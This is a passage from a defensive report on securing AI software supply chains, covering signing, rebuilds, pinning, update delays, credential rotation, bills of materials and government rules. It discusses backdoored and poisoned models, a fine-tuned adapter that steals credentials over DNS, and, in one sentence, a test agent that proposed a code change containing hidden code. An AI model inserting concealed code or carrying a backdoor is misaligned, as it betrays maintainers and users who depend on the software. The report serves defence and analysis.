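Under the new system described in LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide*, Sigstore issues each release run a short-lived certificate tied to LiteLLM's release workflow, the file of instructions that the pipeline follows. The signature goes into Sigstore's public log, Rekor. Users should check that the certificate identifies a workflow in a repository named project-releaser.

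That appears to be the same release repository that the attacker altered in October. If someone repeated the attack today, the workflow would get a genuine certificate, and an agency that checked for exactly the right identity would accept the malware. Keyless signing protects against the theft of a signing key but does little to stop the kind of attack that LiteLLM had just suffered. Sigstore's certificates for GitHub pipelines include the exact version of the code that ran, so an agency could hold back any release made with changed instructions until someone had read the change, although most such changes would be innocent.

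LiteLLM also warns that its identity matches only images it signs. If the agency's contractor adds a plug-in to the official image and rebuilds it, the contractor has to sign the result, and the agency has to check the contractor's identity instead.

### Rebuilding a component to check it

A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Someone outside the project can then rebuild a release and compare its hash with the published file's. If the hashes differ, either the build wasn't reproducible or the published file contains something that didn't come from the source code.

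Rebuilding Orion independently could have exposed the SolarWinds compromise, even though the update's signature was genuine. A second team that built Orion from clean source code on a clean machine would have got a different file from the one SolarWinds shipped. But SolarWinds sold Orion as a closed-source product, so its customers couldn't have rebuilt it themselves.

Ordinary builds of the same code often differ for harmless reasons. The build program may write the time into the file, include the name of a folder on the developer's computer, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers can remove most of these differences by setting a fixed time, sorting the files and recording the version of every tool. The work is tedious, but most of it is needed only once, and each rebuild afterwards takes little more than computer time. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux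 operating system, has made the great majority of its packages reproducible in this way.

Some Python packages consist mostly of copied source files, so a simpler comparison is enough for them. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the corresponding code on GitHub and reported that they all matched. The two malicious versions would have failed this comparison. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) treats a mismatch between a project's source code and its published package as a warning sign in itself.

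The October release would also have failed the comparison, because its code came from a different repository and included compiled malware. But an agency would have benefited only if it had waited for the result before installing the release.

Several independent rebuilders are much harder to compromise than one. If an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each of three rebuilders, and the chances are independent, the probability of compromising all three is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. Real rebuilders are less independent. For example, all three might download the same compromised compiler and produce the same malicious file.

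Rebuilding also can't reveal malicious code that is already in the public source. If the maintainer had accepted the change that AISI's test agent proposed in July, everyone who rebuilt the software would have reproduced the agent's hidden code.

### Why trained models are hard to rebuild

In principle, someone could check a model the same way, by repeating the training and comparing the weights. For a large language model, this would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The checker would also need the training data, which most developers keep private, and any web pages used in training may have changed since.

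Even a checker with the money and data to repeat the training would almost certainly get different weights. Some of the randomness is easy to control. Training starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, but a program generates both from a starting value, called a seed, which the developer can record.

Rounding is harder to control. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In the format that Python uses,

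$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, \qquad 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.$$

A graphics processor splits a long sum between thousands of small units and may combine their results in whichever order they finish, which can slightly change the total. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so the difference between two runs gradually grows. PyTorch can be set to use only methods that always add in the same order. These are often slower, and PyTorch still doesn't guarantee identical results on different hardware or with different versions of the library.

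The checker can't solve this by accepting weights that are merely close. Rounding may make two honest training runs differ slightly in every weight, and a backdoor also consists of slight changes to weights. A tolerance wide enough to allow for the rounding could let the backdoor through.

Repeating part of the training would be cheaper. Suppose a developer saves the weights at 1,000 points during training, and an outside checker repeats ten randomly chosen stretches between them. If the developer, or an intruder, had tampered with a share $s$ of the stretches, the chance of picking at least one of those is about

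$$1 - (1 - s)^{10}.$$

This is 65% if a tenth of the stretches were tampered with and 1% if only one was, and the checker would still have to distinguish the tampering from rounding.

The last steps before delivery are much easier to check. Converting a pickle file to safetensors involves no training, and compressing a model often involves none either, so both usually give the same result each time. The benefits agency can download the signed original and run the conversion itself instead of trusting a stranger's compressed copy. To check a copy already in use, it can compare that copy's hash with the hash of its own result, provided it knows which version of the conversion program the stranger used.

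A government could afford to repeat a fine-tuning run as small as the one that produced Haryati and Zychlinski's credential-stealing adapter. An agency could require its contractor to hand over the training examples, the seed and the exact software versions, and to train on the same type of processor that the agency has. If the agency's rerun produced identical weights, it would know that nobody had secretly altered them after training. It would still have to examine the training examples, because a rerun on poisoned data would reproduce the backdoor.

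## Delaying, testing and confining updates

The malicious LiteLLM release of October would have passed most checks that an agency could run that day, but PyPI stopped offering it after less than two hours, so an agency that was slow to update would never have received it. Few agencies can rebuild every package or repeat a contractor's training run, but all can decide when to install an update and how much of their network it can reach. Delaying updates is also risky, because some fix flaws that attackers are already using.

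### One update, from release to rollback

Suppose LiteLLM publishes a new version of its gateway on a Monday, and the benefits agency runs the previous version on ten servers. A sound process would go roughly like this:

1. Nothing changes on the servers. Their settings name the exact old version and its hash, a practice known as pinning, so a restart or rebuild installs the same files as before.
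2. The agency's private mirror, an internal registry with copies of outside packages, fetches the new version and its dependencies. The servers can download only from the mirror, so a contractor can't skip the process by installing straight from PyPI.
3. The mirror holds the new version back for seven days. At the end, staff look for public warnings and confirm that PyPI still offers the version.
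4. Staff install it on an isolated test machine with invented claims and fake credentials, and record every connection it tries to make.
5. One of the ten servers switches to the new version for a few days. Staff compare its errors, memory use, network traffic and costs with those of the other nine.
6. The other nine servers switch.
7. If something goes wrong, the agency goes back to the old version, which the mirror has kept.

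This process is useful even if nobody attacks LiteLLM. In July 2026, versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 broke a cost-saving feature for some users of Anthropic's coding assistant. LiteLLM reports that affected teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold while every answer stayed correct, so a test that checked only the answers would have missed the fault. In September, version 1.100.0 repeatedly crashed one customer's servers, but only when a model supplier was failing and a database was unreachable at the same time. Few test machines would reproduce that combination. LiteLLM released a corrected version four days after labelling 1.100.0 stable, so a customer who waited a week could have installed the corrected version instead.

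The isolated test is weaker against a careful attacker. It would probably have caught LiteLLM 1.82.8, which froze the machines it ran on, but not the SolarWinds backdoor, which stayed inactive on test networks. If all ten servers hold the same supplier keys, malware on the one trial server can steal all of them, and going back to the old version won't recover them. The trial server therefore needs its own keys.

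Model files can follow the same route, but a hosted model can't, because the supplier controls its updates.

### Pinning to a tag or to a hash

Anyone with write access to a project can move a tag to different code, as the Trivy attackers did in March. An attacker can't make a hash point to different code, so a pipeline that named the full hash of trivy-action's original code would have kept running that code. CERT-EU therefore advises organisations to use full hashes for every add-on in their GitHub pipelines. Hashes protect software images in the same way. In October, the tag "main-stable" pointed to malware, but the hash of a clean image would still have pointed to that image.

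Version numbers on PyPI are safer than tags but less safe than hashes. One version can include several files, for different kinds of computer, and a publisher can add files later. An attacker with a stolen token could use this to add malware to a version that users already trusted. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Newer releases can still receive new files, but an agency that has recorded the hashes would reject the extra file. PyPI warns that pip freeze, a command many developers use to record their packages, lists only names and versions. An agency needs a lock file, which also lists the hashes.

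Strict pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official image in March, as Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* also notes, but it can fail. If a contractor records the hash while a malicious version is available, the agency will install that version every time. A pinned program can also download something unpinned when it runs, as LiteLLM's own pipeline did when it fetched the newest Trivy. And if an agency pins only the packages it chose, their dependencies can still change.

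*Pinning Is Futile* (2025) found that only 0.83% of the npm version requirements in its data fixed an exact version. It argues that securing a few critical projects protects npm as a whole more than having each developer pin direct dependencies. In its model of the dependency network, pinning inside 100 carefully chosen packages cut the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. An agency running a finished application can pin every package in it, including transitive dependencies, so the title is too pessimistic for such an agency. But the 30% reduction shows how much an agency's risk depends on what package maintainers do.

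Pinning also becomes riskier the longer a version stays pinned. LiteLLM 1.82.6 was the last version before the March malware, so many users presumably pinned it. LiteLLM later disclosed a vulnerability in the code that checks the gateway's access keys, affecting versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. An agency that pinned 1.82.6 in March and never updated it would have avoided the malware but would still be running the vulnerable code.

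### How long to wait

Even a one-day wait would have outlasted both LiteLLM attacks, since the malicious versions were available for less than three hours each time. The same group attacked the telnyx package three days after LiteLLM, and PyPI says the malicious versions were available for 3 hours 42 minutes. PyPI's guidance uses a three-day wait as an example. The Python installer uv can already enforce a waiting period, and PyPI said in April that pip would soon have a similar setting.

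Three days is probably too short a wait as a general rule. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) describes a review by William Woodruff of ten supply chain attacks, eight of which had windows of less than a week. This is the closest available evidence to a measurement of the effect of waiting, but it is weak. Even if the ten attacks were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. They weren't a random sample, and the review couldn't include undiscovered attacks. It also didn't compare organisations that waited with similar ones that didn't. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) looks at how popular projects adopt and abandon a waiting period, which should at least show whether developers find one tolerable.

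A week's delay is too short to stop some attacks. The malicious version of postmark-mcp entered a public database only after nine days, and an agency would have had to wait more than seven months to avoid the compromised SolarWinds updates. Waiting also doesn't help against a backdoor in a model's weights if nobody is looking for one.

The redirected Trivy tags are a different kind of exception. *Dependency cooldowns* distinguishes the Trivy attack from the LiteLLM and axios attacks, in which the attackers published new versions. A rule based on a version's age would have let the new Trivy code through because the tags pointing to it were years old. An agency needs both to wait before updating and to pin to a hash, because the two measures cover different attacks.

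Waiting periods also create a free-rider problem, since they work only if somebody else finds the malware. Callum McMahon discovered the March attack because he received LiteLLM within minutes of the upload and his laptop froze. If every user had waited a week, he would not have discovered it that way. Security companies reduce this problem because they examine new packages as a business, without waiting for customers to install them. PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically after members of a trusted group reported it. Attackers can still adapt by writing malware that does nothing for ten days, and they will have more reason to if waiting becomes common.

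### When waiting is the danger

On 5 October 2026, the FBI removed a contractor after a breach exposed sensitive personal details of thousands of bureau employees. *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* (Winter and Satter, 2026) quotes the bureau's cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, as saying that the contractor had "failed to implement a security patch explicitly issued to secure the platform". The FBI didn't name the platform or the company that managed it. Two sources told the reporters that the platform was PeopleSoft, Oracle's personnel software, and that the consulting firm Accenture managed it. The hacking group ShinyHunters, which had published the European Commission's data in March, said it had broken into the FBI's job site through PeopleSoft.

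PeopleSoft isn't an AI component, but an agency can neglect a gateway in the same way. The case shows that a missed fix can seriously harm a government, but not whether a seven-day wait is too long, because the FBI didn't say in its statement how long the fix had been available.

In *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, LiteLLM's Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue that the time users can safely wait before installing a fix has become very short. A fix reveals which lines of code were wrong, and an attacker can ask an AI model to compare the old and new code and work out the flaw. They write that they now assume attacks follow releases, whereas attacks used to follow published warnings.

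In October, LiteLLM tested an alternative, giving a security fix to affected customers before publishing it. The fix was for a critical flaw in gateways run by customers with an enterprise licence. Anyone who could reach such a gateway over the network could become its administrator without logging in, and in some set-ups could then run code on the server. LiteLLM finished the fix on 6 October, gave it to those customers through a private registry, and published it on 27 October.

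During the trial, staff had to build, test and publish every release twice, and the release engineers spent most of the three weeks on this and on adding fixes to older versions. Reaching customers was harder than building the registry, and the secrecy lasted a week longer than planned because some customers had not yet installed the fix. Jensen and colleagues give no figures on attacks, and early access to fixes also helps LiteLLM sell licences, but their reasoning is still sound because AI models are good at reading code. LiteLLM has since opened a permanent private registry. When it announced the plan, it was still considering how to include users of the free version, so an agency on that version may get the fix for a severe flaw at the same time as attackers.

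According to Wang, the hurry was also why LiteLLM had relaxed the approval rule that the October attacker exploited, while the private trial was still running.

### A separate rule for urgent fixes

A simple calculation shows why security fixes need their own rule. Let $m$ be the share of new releases that are malicious, $F(d)$ the share of those that someone discovers within $d$ days, and $x(d)$ the chance that an attacker exploits the agency's unpatched flaw in that time. If both kinds of attack do equal harm, waiting is safer when

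$$m \times F(d) > x(d).$$

Suppose that one release in 5,000 is malicious and that others discover 80% of malicious releases within a week. Waiting a week then avoids a 0.016% risk of installing a malicious release. If the release fixes nothing important, $x$ is close to zero and the agency should wait. If it fixes a flaw that has a 1% chance of being exploited that week, waiting adds about 60 times as much risk as it avoids. These figures are invented, but moderate changes to them wouldn't reverse the answer.

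Many update tools already exempt security updates from the waiting period. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose new versions of dependencies, do so by default, according to PyPI. Datadog Security Labs points out that waiting does not protect against accidental flaws in packages that are already installed.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* points out that a waiting period can't distinguish an urgent fix from malware disguised as one. (Sonatype sells a package filter, which it recommends using alongside a waiting period.) In October, LiteLLM's official pipeline published the malicious version 1.107.0 six days before it published the genuine fix for the critical flaw. An agency eager for security fixes could easily have installed the malicious version by mistake.

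Agencies should therefore skip the seven-day wait for an urgent fix but still follow the other steps. Staff can test the fix for an hour instead of a day and run it on one server for an afternoon. They should confirm with an existing contact at the maker that the release is genuine, and choose the fixed version closest to the one they run. LiteLLM published its October fix for four release lines, so an agency running 1.103 could install 1.103.10 and avoid the unrelated changes in three later lines.

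The agency can also lower $x$ while it tests by limiting what can connect to the gateway. Only someone who could reach the gateway over the network could use the October flaw. If the benefits agency's gateway had accepted connections only from the document assistant, an outsider would have had to break into the assistant before using the flaw, and each day of testing would have carried much less risk.

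### Limiting what a bad update can reach

Some malicious updates will get through any process, so the agency should also limit what they can access. A credential can be restricted to one task and set to expire after perhaps an hour. If LiteLLM's PyPI token had lasted only an hour, it would probably have expired before the attackers used it in March.

Short-lived credentials don't help while the malware is still running, though. According to Cornelißen, the October malware requested the credentials of the machine it was on from the cloud provider's service. Such a service issues new credentials as the old ones expire, so malware can keep collecting them until someone removes it. How much the attacker gains depends on what those credentials allow.

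Release pipelines deserve the most attention because they tend to have the widest access. CERT-EU advises organisations to check whether their pipelines need cloud keys and, if they do, to give those keys as few rights as possible. An agency can also split a pipeline into separate jobs. A vulnerability scanner needs to read the code, so it can run in a job that has the code but no keys. A later job without the scanner can hold the publishing key.

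Blocking outbound connections limits the damage if malware finds a key. The gateway needs to reach only its model suppliers and a few internal systems, so the firewall can allow those addresses and refuse everything else. One address that the March malware contacted used the name of Checkmarx, the maker of KICS. Trend Micro says the attackers chose this name to get past lists of allowed addresses. It would get past a list that allowed any address containing "checkmarx", and would fool someone skimming a log, but a list of exact addresses would block it.

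Even a strict list of allowed destinations can let stolen data out. CERT-EU, citing Aqua, notes that the group's tools could also send stolen data through GitHub, which many pipelines have to reach. Haryati and Zychlinski's model sent its credential out through domain name lookups.

The small model that sorts documents can be confined much more tightly than the gateway. It receives pages and returns labels, so its server needs no internet connection and no credentials beyond those for that exchange. A reverse shell launched by a malicious pickle file would therefore fail to connect. But isolation wouldn't stop a backdoor that marks certain applications as complete, because the server has to be allowed to return labels.

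Monitoring can help catch malicious updates that get past the other measures. CERT-EU recommends alerts for pipelines that read unexpected secrets, contact unknown addresses or use cloud services in unusual ways. An agency can also plant decoys, which are fake keys that no legitimate program would use. The attackers who targeted the Commission ran a tool that tests whether AWS keys work, so a decoy key might have triggered an alert on the first day.

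### The Commission breach, measure by measure

CERT-EU's account of the breach shows where each measure would have applied. The effects below are inferences from its timeline, and CERT-EU doesn't say which measures the Commission already had.

| Step in the breach | Measure | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March: the Commission receives a compromised Trivy through normal update channels | Pinning to a hash; a waiting period | Stopped it. Waiting alone would have worked only if this was a new release, not a redirected tag |
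| Trivy obtains an AWS key | A scanning job without cloud keys | Stopped it |
| The key leaves the Commission's systems | A list of allowed outbound addresses | Probably stopped it, unless the data left through an allowed service such as GitHub |
| The attackers use the key the same day | A key with few rights that expires within the hour | Limited it, and perhaps stopped it |
| They search for more credentials and test them | Monitoring for unusual requests; decoy keys | Revealed it up to five days earlier |
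| They add a new key to an existing user | A rule against creating keys; an alert when someone does | Stopped or revealed it |
| They copy out the websites' data | Separate access for each client; traffic monitoring | Limited or revealed it |

The Commission's monitoring worked, but the first alerts came five days after the theft of the key. The measures in the first two rows would have required only a longer line in a settings file and a pipeline split in two, and would have cost far less than the response did.

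Nobody seems to have measured how often outbound blocking, divided pipelines or staged release stop attacks of this kind. The argument for them relies on tracing known attacks, as in the table. This method tends to overstate how well a defence works, because the attackers weren't trying to get around it.

### Replacing stolen credentials

LiteLLM and Datadog Security Labs both advise treating every credential on an affected machine as stolen. Datadog also recommends searching for hidden programs and unusual traffic as well as the compromised package.

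Malware that is still running can steal newly issued keys, and Aqua may have lost its replacement credentials in a similar way after the first Trivy theft. Staff should therefore first cut the machine off from the network, save its logs, and create the new credentials on a clean computer. They should then rebuild the machine from a known safe version, since deleting the package may leave a backdoor behind. They should also cancel any keys the attackers created. After the October attack, LiteLLM removed every member but one from its GitHub organisation and began revoking all its tokens, assuming the attacker might have copied them all. This is disruptive, but it avoids guessing which tokens were stolen.

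On many services, an old key keeps working after a new one is created, until someone disables it. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont had tested some of the keys exposed in March and found that they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them. One researcher's finding about one unnamed organisation doesn't show how common the problem is. But LiteLLM made a similar mistake with the administrative key it leaked in May, which staff had marked for cancellation but never cancelled.

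After replacing a credential, someone should try to log in with the old one and record that the service refused it. This takes about a minute per key.

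## Component inventories and government purchasing rules

An agency can't replace stolen keys until it knows which systems ran the compromised release. It can find them in minutes with a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components, if someone has kept the list complete. The list is called an SBOM for ordinary software and an AIBOM for an AI system. Governments largely agree on what these lists should contain, but few laws yet require suppliers to provide them.

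### A sample entry

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 other agencies wrote the newest baseline for software, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Each component's entry should give its name, version, producer, licence and hash, and the other components it needs. The baseline covers transitive dependencies as well as top-level ones, which were the only kind the 2021 version covered.

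Fields specific to AI are in a separate document from May. In it, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) describes seven groups of fields, including groups for models, datasets and security measures. An entry for the benefits agency's small model might look like this, with invented names and hashes:

| Field | Sample entry | Use to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | TenancySort 3.2 | Identifies the copy in use |
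| Supplier | Contractor A (fine-tuning); University B (base model) | Shows whom to call |
| Base model | PageReader-small 1.4, hash 7b1e…c02f | Links the model to its original |
| Hash of the weights file | SHA-256, 3a9d…41e6 | Shows whether the installed file is the listed one |
| Datasets | 40,000 tenancy agreements, hash 58c0…9ab7; a public document collection, hash unknown | Traces data that later turns out to be poisoned |
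| Libraries | PyTorch, safetensors and 31 other packages, each with its version and hash | Finds compromised packages |
| Author and date of the list | Contractor A, after the build, 12 November 2026 | Shows how current the list is |
| Unknown | Training data of the base model | Shows where the list stops |

Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the base model's line is the only link between the fine-tuned model and the original. The last line follows the rule in CISA's document that a list's author should mark missing information and state whether it is unknown or withheld. The distinction matters because a contractor that doesn't know how its base model was trained poses a different problem from one that refuses to disclose it.

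A contractor could fill in the G7 group's hash field with a hash of the weights alone. The agency should ask for a hash of every file in the model's folder, because an attack can also come through a loading script or a chat template.

### The day a component is reported compromised

Suppose PyPI has just announced that LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 are malicious. An agency with good inventories would do roughly the following:

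1. Search every inventory, including its contractors', for the package and the two versions. This should also find copies that arrived as a dependency of something else.
2. Search the inventories of earlier builds. A server that installed 1.82.8 at 11:00 and was clean again after the next morning's rebuild has a clean current list, but the attackers may still have its keys.
3. Look up which credentials each affected machine held, and replace them. A bill of materials doesn't list credentials, so the agency needs a separate record of them.
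4. Ask the operators of shared platforms and hosted services the same question, because the agency's inventories cover only its own systems.
5. Check how complete the lists are for systems without a match.

An agency has to keep its old component inventories, a step people tend to skip. An inventory that each new build overwrites is no help in investigating an attack that lasted less than three hours.

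If a registry withdrew a model instead of a package, staff would find TenancySort by searching the base-model fields, even though the registry's notice would not include its name or hash.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) normally lists what is inside a product, so searching SBOMs would not have found Trivy at the European Commission, because Trivy was a tool in the release pipeline. CERT-EU advises organisations to keep an inventory of pipeline dependencies as well.

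### What an inventory can't show

A bill of materials helps only after somebody has discovered that a component is bad. Every line of the sample entry can be correct even if University B's model contains an unknown backdoor. The contractor can also truthfully list a public document collection as a dataset without knowing that an attacker added 250 documents to it.

An agency that uses a hosted model can list the supplier, the model's name and the version it requests, but the entry wouldn't change if the supplier replaced the weights under the same version name. CISA and its partners haven't settled how to apply SBOMs to hosted software, which can change so often that a new list for each change might overwhelm both supplier and customer.

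The G7 group acknowledges that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself and has to feed into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. It also considered a field for how much an AI system may decide on its own, but left it out. That field could have helped agencies respond to a compromise, because they would want to deal with an agent that can send email and change records before a model that sorts pages.

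### How complete real inventories are

Few model publishers provide the information that an AIBOM needs. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an open-source tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool's scores averaged 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. About 73% of the AIBOMs named a licence and 39% named any dataset. Fewer than 10% included an assessment of safety risks, and only 211 had a description with real content.

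The average of 54 makes the lists look better than they are, because every model received the full 20 points for required fields, such as a format version and a serial number, which the tool can fill in without the publisher's help. But the tool may also have missed information that publishers did provide. It found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe, since model descriptions often have a section on that. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect the results. The dataset figure matters most here, because an agency that learned of a poisoned dataset could search for it in about two lists out of five.

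SBOMs for ordinary software have existed for longer, but they aren't reliable either. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 software projects. On average, the tools agreed on only 8% to 13% of packages, depending on the programming language. When they repeated the test a year later with the October 2025 versions, they found the same basic problems, and some tools gave different results from their earlier versions.

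*Mind the Gap* (2026) measured how completely SBOM tools list a project's dependencies. Syft listed 44% of the dependencies of JavaScript projects, and Trivy, which makes SBOMs as well as scanning for flaws, listed 33%. For projects written in Rust, the figures were 100% and 84%. If a compromised JavaScript package were as likely to be missing as any other, a search of Syft's lists would overlook it more than half the time, so finding no match for Mastra would be weak evidence that it was absent.

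According to *Beyond Compliance* (2026), GitHub's automatic SBOMs lack supplier information and often don't give an exact version. When the version is missing, a search for LiteLLM 1.82.8 must either flag every system that has any LiteLLM or miss some that have the bad version.

These results cast doubt on CISA's document, which explains one of its changes by stating that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". That may be a reasonable expectation of a careful supplier, but an agency shouldn't assume that the data it receives is accurate.

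Much of the inaccuracy in software bills of materials (SBOMs) may come from the files given to the tools that generate them. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) studied 2,414 projects in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* and found that the tools produce accurate, consistent lists from a lock file. Earlier studies mostly used project files, which name only direct dependencies and often give a range of versions. *Mind the Gap* found that Syft and Trivy produce an empty SBOM if there is no lock file. Agencies should therefore require contractors to generate SBOMs from lock files. A lock file doesn't cover the AI model itself, though, because it records packages, not weights or training data.

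When vulnerability scanners used accurate component lists in Zhou and colleagues' study, 92% of the alarms that the researchers checked by hand were false, mainly because the program never ran the faulty code. Tracing which functions the program calls removed 61.9% of the false alarms. Out of 100 original alarms, about 35 false ones would remain, along with all 8 real ones if the method discarded none of them.

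Checking whether a program reaches the affected code is reasonable for accidental flaws but risky for malicious packages. The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 and Mastra could run without the agency's program calling any of the package's code. Finding a malicious release in the inventory is therefore enough reason to start replacing keys.

### The eight-nation guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published its guidance on AI supply chains on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. Its partners are the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. They divide the supply chain into six parts:

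| Part | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Training data | Quarantine and test outside datasets before use; check hashes and signatures; remove sensitive details |
| Models | Use file formats that exclude code; keep a registry of approved versions; test behaviour before use and periodically afterwards |
| Software | Scan and test it; maintain an SBOM; give it only the permissions it needs |
| Infrastructure | Keep logs; manage AI systems over a separate network with its own logins |
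| Hardware | Accept only signed drivers and firmware; verify the software that starts the machine |
| Third-party services | Assess suppliers; write audit rights, limits on the use of data and security duties into contracts |

The agencies also tell organisations to require both an SBOM and an AIBOM, and to make sure suppliers report incidents when they discover them.

Most of this advice is sound, but some of the measures are weaker than they look. The agencies call using trusted sources a simple and effective protection, though not a complete one, yet LiteLLM, Mastra and Trivy were all reputable projects when attackers altered them. They also suggest compressing or fine-tuning a model before use. This can break up malware stored in the model's weights, but it is a poor defence against a trained-in backdoor, which can survive further training.

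None of the guidance is binding. The agencies leave each organisation to decide which measures to take first and how to apply them. A department can make a measure binding on its own suppliers by copying it into a contract.

### US rules after January 2026

After SolarWinds, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-18 in 2022, requiring agencies to obtain written assurances from software suppliers. Suppliers had to attest to their own practices (*OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). A senior company official signed a standard form stating that the company followed certain secure development practices.

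OMB withdrew the memorandum and a companion policy on 23 January 2026. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop assurance policies that suit their own risks. They may keep using the form, and they may add a contract clause that requires an SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, the clause should cover the software running in production.

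Unlike a bill of materials, the compulsory inventory does not have to list the components inside each system. An agency could comply by listing "document assistant, Contractor A" and still not know that the assistant contained LiteLLM.

Agencies that rent hosted models also deal with FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services so that agencies can reuse an assessment instead of each doing their own. Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Assessors examine how a supplier controls access, fixes flaws and handles incidents, among other things. They don't search a model's weights for backdoors, so an authorised supplier could still deliver a harmful model.

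A separate law covers AI security at the Defense Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes two relevant sections. Section 1512 requires the department to write a security policy for all the AI it uses, covering risks such as poisoned data and counterfeit parts. Section 1513 requires it to develop a framework of security requirements for the AI it buys. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported section 1513, lists supply chain risks, tampering and incident reporting among the subjects the framework must cover.

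The act became law on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, but section 1513 sets no deadline for contractors to comply. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the department only had to plan a timetable and report its progress to Congress by 16 June 2026. It also has to weigh the benefit of each requirement against how much it would slow AI down. The requirements will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. They may be slow to take effect, as an earlier certification scheme for defence contractors, which began with the 2020 act, took years to do so.

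### The dispute over supplier attestations

The main argument for compulsory attestations is that they give the government leverage over suppliers. A benefits agency acting alone has little power to make a large software company answer questions about its release pipeline, but a company that wants to sell to the whole federal government has a strong reason to complete the government's form. A knowingly false statement could also lead to prosecution, which gives the company official who signs the form a reason to check the answers with the engineers.

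Withdrawing the requirement may not reduce paperwork. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, expects more uncertainty for sellers because an ad hoc approach has replaced a standard process. If twenty agencies each write their own questions, a supplier to all of them would complete twenty forms instead of one. The change wasn't a complete surprise, since the administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing regulations, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes.

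The case against attestations is that suppliers vouched for themselves. The form covered general practices rather than particular releases, and a signature didn't mean that anyone had inspected the pipeline. Even an honest attestation can give little assurance. In the summer of 2026, LiteLLM's executives could have truthfully described a separate release repository, signed images and strict approval of each release, but the team had relaxed the approval rule by the time of the October attack.

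The form also had large gaps for AI. It didn't apply to open-source software that agencies obtained free of charge, or separately to third-party components inside a product. It would not have covered the free version of LiteLLM or most models on Hugging Face.

Vought's word "unproven" is fair, because there seems to be no good measurement of whether attestations prevented any attack. But the memorandum gives no evidence that each agency's own approach will work better, and the agencies with the fewest security staff are the least able to design one. They would do better to ask for things they can check. For example, an agency can compare an SBOM, unlike an attestation, with the packages on its servers, and it learns something useful about a supplier that sends a careless one.

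### European and British rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds suppliers directly and covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, whether or not the buyer is a government. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours, and inform affected users. Severe incidents are defined to include those that put malicious code into a product, which describes a compromised update well.

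Even 24 hours is slow compared with these attacks. A report made the day after LiteLLM's October release would have come too late to stop any installation, but in time to tell agencies to replace their keys.

According to CISA's document, the act also requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. That duty starts in December 2027. Manufacturers don't have to give the SBOM to customers, so a benefits agency will still need a contract clause to get it. The act generally doesn't cover a model that a company sells purely as an online service, or free software that a developer publishes outside any business.

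Article 21 of Regulation 2023/2841 separately requires the EU's own institutions to report significant incidents to CERT-EU within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. In the Trivy breach, the Commission informed CERT-EU the day after its first alerts. The rule seems to have worked as intended, but the 24 hours began only with those alerts, days after the attackers got in. The rule also does not cover reports to the other bodies on the hosting service.

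The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, with 13 principles that include securing the supply chain and documenting data and models. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned it into a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223. Under the code, developers should publish hashes of the model components they release, and an organisation that uses a poorly documented model should be able to justify the choice in writing. A British department that wants to enforce either measure has to put it in a contract.

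### Excluding a supplier

A government can also refuse to use a supplier. In the US, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 allows agencies to exclude a company or product that presents a supply chain risk. Broadly, this is the risk that someone will sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or otherwise manipulate it to spy on its users or disrupt their work. The agency doesn't have to show that this has already happened.

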